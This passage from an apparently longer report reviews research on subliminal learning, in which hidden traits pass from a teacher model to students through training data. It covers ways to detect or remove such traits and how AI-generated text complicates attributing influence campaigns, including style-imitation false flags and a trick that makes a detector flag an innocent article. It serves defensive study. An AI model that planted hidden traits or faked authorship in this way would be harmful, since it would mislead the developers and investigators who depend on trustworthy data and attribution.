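Paraphrasing is an unreliable remedy. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reworded the prompts in biased training data and found that student models still acquired the trait in many configurations. Changing the training method worked better. Paraphrasing can also introduce the trait if the paraphrasing model has it, as in the experiments by Gisler and colleagues. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicated that result with a Llama model and a preference for tigers.

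Filtering by influence gives mixed results. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) used gradient methods related to those in the traceback experiments to rank training data by its contribution to an animal preference. For one model and a preference for dogs, the top 10% of tokens produced the same effect as the full dataset, so the ranking had identified the influential data. For elephants, the same method separated such data from the rest much less clearly.

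Ranking whole examples was less reliable than ranking tokens. With a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, no method for ranking examples worked clearly except on dogs. The simplest method, which compares only gradient directions as UTrace does, was among the weakest. Traceback may therefore fail on this kind of data even when the developer has complete training records.

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), replacing up to 20% of the biased teacher's data with data from a trusted model reduced the unwanted preference, but the student also learned fewer of the skills the developers wanted. Another remedy, a training prompt that openly requests the unwanted trait, worked better the more precisely it described the trait, but a developer who doesn't know what to look for can't describe it precisely.

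Egan and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require knowing the trait. The developer takes several datasets from one teacher, trains a copy of the same base model on each, and records how the parameters change. The skills learned should vary between datasets, such as code and dialogue, while a trait of the teacher should appear in all of them to a similar degree. The method therefore favours parameter changes with a high average and low variance across datasets.

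In a simplified example, three datasets change a coding skill by 2, 6 and 10 units and a hidden preference by 0.9, 1 and 1.1. The skill has the larger average, 6 against 1, but dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.6 for the skill and 150 for the preference, so the preference stands out. The developer can then exaggerate that change in the model and see which topics start to appear in its output.

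On seven new tasks, the method recovered animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance. But it always returns some direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also needs several datasets known to come from one teacher, so, like the reply to the detection limit, it assumes the grouping that an attribution analyst may be trying to establish.

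Finding a hidden trait would also not show where it came from. The supplier may have planted it, the teacher's developer may have caused it by accident, or someone may have poisoned the teacher earlier. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording where data came from and testing the model that generated it, which at least gives an investigator a model to examine.

### False flags and ordinary machine text

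A false flag is evidence that someone plants to make another party look responsible. Models have made it easier to plant one kind of false flag, text that imitates a particular writer. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two Reddit comments in the style of each of 565 users, giving it only the username and forum. They then asked the same model who had written the comments.

| Users | Named from at least one imitation |
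|---|---|
| Familiar to the model and identified from real comments | 74 of 166 (45%) |
| Familiar but not identified | 9 of 219 (4%) |
| Identified but not familiar | 5 of 31 (16%) |
| Neither | 0 of 149 |

The test suggests that style is weakest as evidence against people who have published a lot, because a model can recognise and imitate their writing habits. An obscure contractor's style is harder for a model to imitate from memory, though someone with samples of the contractor's writing could supply them. The test doesn't show that its imitations would fool people, or even a different model.

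Tools that detect machine-generated text can also give misleading results. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues showed that people could write text that a watermark detector attributed to a model. They also tested a detector that compares suspicious text with a provider's stored outputs. If someone asks the model to paraphrase an innocent person's article, the provider stores a close match, and the detector flags the original as generated. An investigator could check for this trick by finding out whether the article was online before the provider stored the paraphrase.

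Ordinary chatbot use can produce patterns similar to those of a false flag without anyone planning it. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated 31.1% of the tokens in quality-filtered web text from August 2026. Suppose an archive has 10,000 honest pages about dams and 400 pages from a campaign that uses AI to generate all its text. If 31% of the honest pages are also AI-generated, a perfect detector of AI text will flag 3,500 pages, and only 11% of them will belong to the campaign.

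Honest authors who use the same model produce similar text without coordinating. Developers also make attribution harder when they use a model to rewrite web text before training, as Olmo 3's developers did with forum posts. The rewritten versions may share a style that none of the original authors had.

These alternatives lead to different predictions. An ordinary cause should also affect pages unrelated to the dam, so the analyst can look for the same phrases in generated text on other subjects. A false flag may fit the accused party's public habits but conflict with records that an imitator couldn't reach. If pages written in South's style were hosted on North's private server, the style would be a less trustworthy clue than the server.

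### Evidence outside the text

Machine-generated text weakens clues about infrastructure the least, because rewording an article doesn't change who registered the domain or received its advertising income. The internal interface shared by the Pravda sites would have been just as revealing if a language model had written every article. Page design is less reliable evidence, because unrelated sites may share code if their operators asked the same model to build them, just as they may share phrases.

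Timing also remains useful, but a burst of articles is weaker evidence than it once was. A person might need a day to write 50 articles, so 50 articles published within minutes of a news event once suggested they had been prepared in advance. A model can produce them immediately, and many unrelated publishers may react to the same news. Regular working hours, shared pauses and simultaneous changes of subject are better evidence of coordination, if they are rarer among unrelated sites that also publish generated text.

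With signed provenance, a publisher uses a private key to sign a fingerprint of an article, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes one word, the check fails. A valid signature shows that whoever held the key signed that exact text, whether a person or a model wrote it.

A covert operator has little reason to sign anything, and one that does sign may use a front company's name. An unsigned page is suspicious only if honest publishers nearly always sign. Signatures are more useful for identifying trustworthy material, such as the verified leak measurements that list-decodable learning requires. This works only if both the crawler and the developer keep the signatures, and even then a signature doesn't show who paid for the article.

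The most direct evidence of who ordered generated text is in the AI provider's account records. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use these records in their threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and accounts they have closed. Depending on what a provider keeps, the records may include the instructions, the finished text, login times, network addresses and payment details. If the articles for both North's and South's sites came from one account, that would link the firms far more firmly than any similarity in style. The instructions might also contain the client's brief.

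An account in these records may not correspond to one customer. One person can open many accounts, and a reseller's account can mix requests from unrelated customers. Outsiders usually see only what the provider publishes, so they can't check how it linked the accounts or how many similar ones it missed. Each provider can examine only its own service. If North used one company's model and South another's, each provider would see only part of the campaign. If both firms ran a downloaded model on their own computers, no provider would have a record of it.
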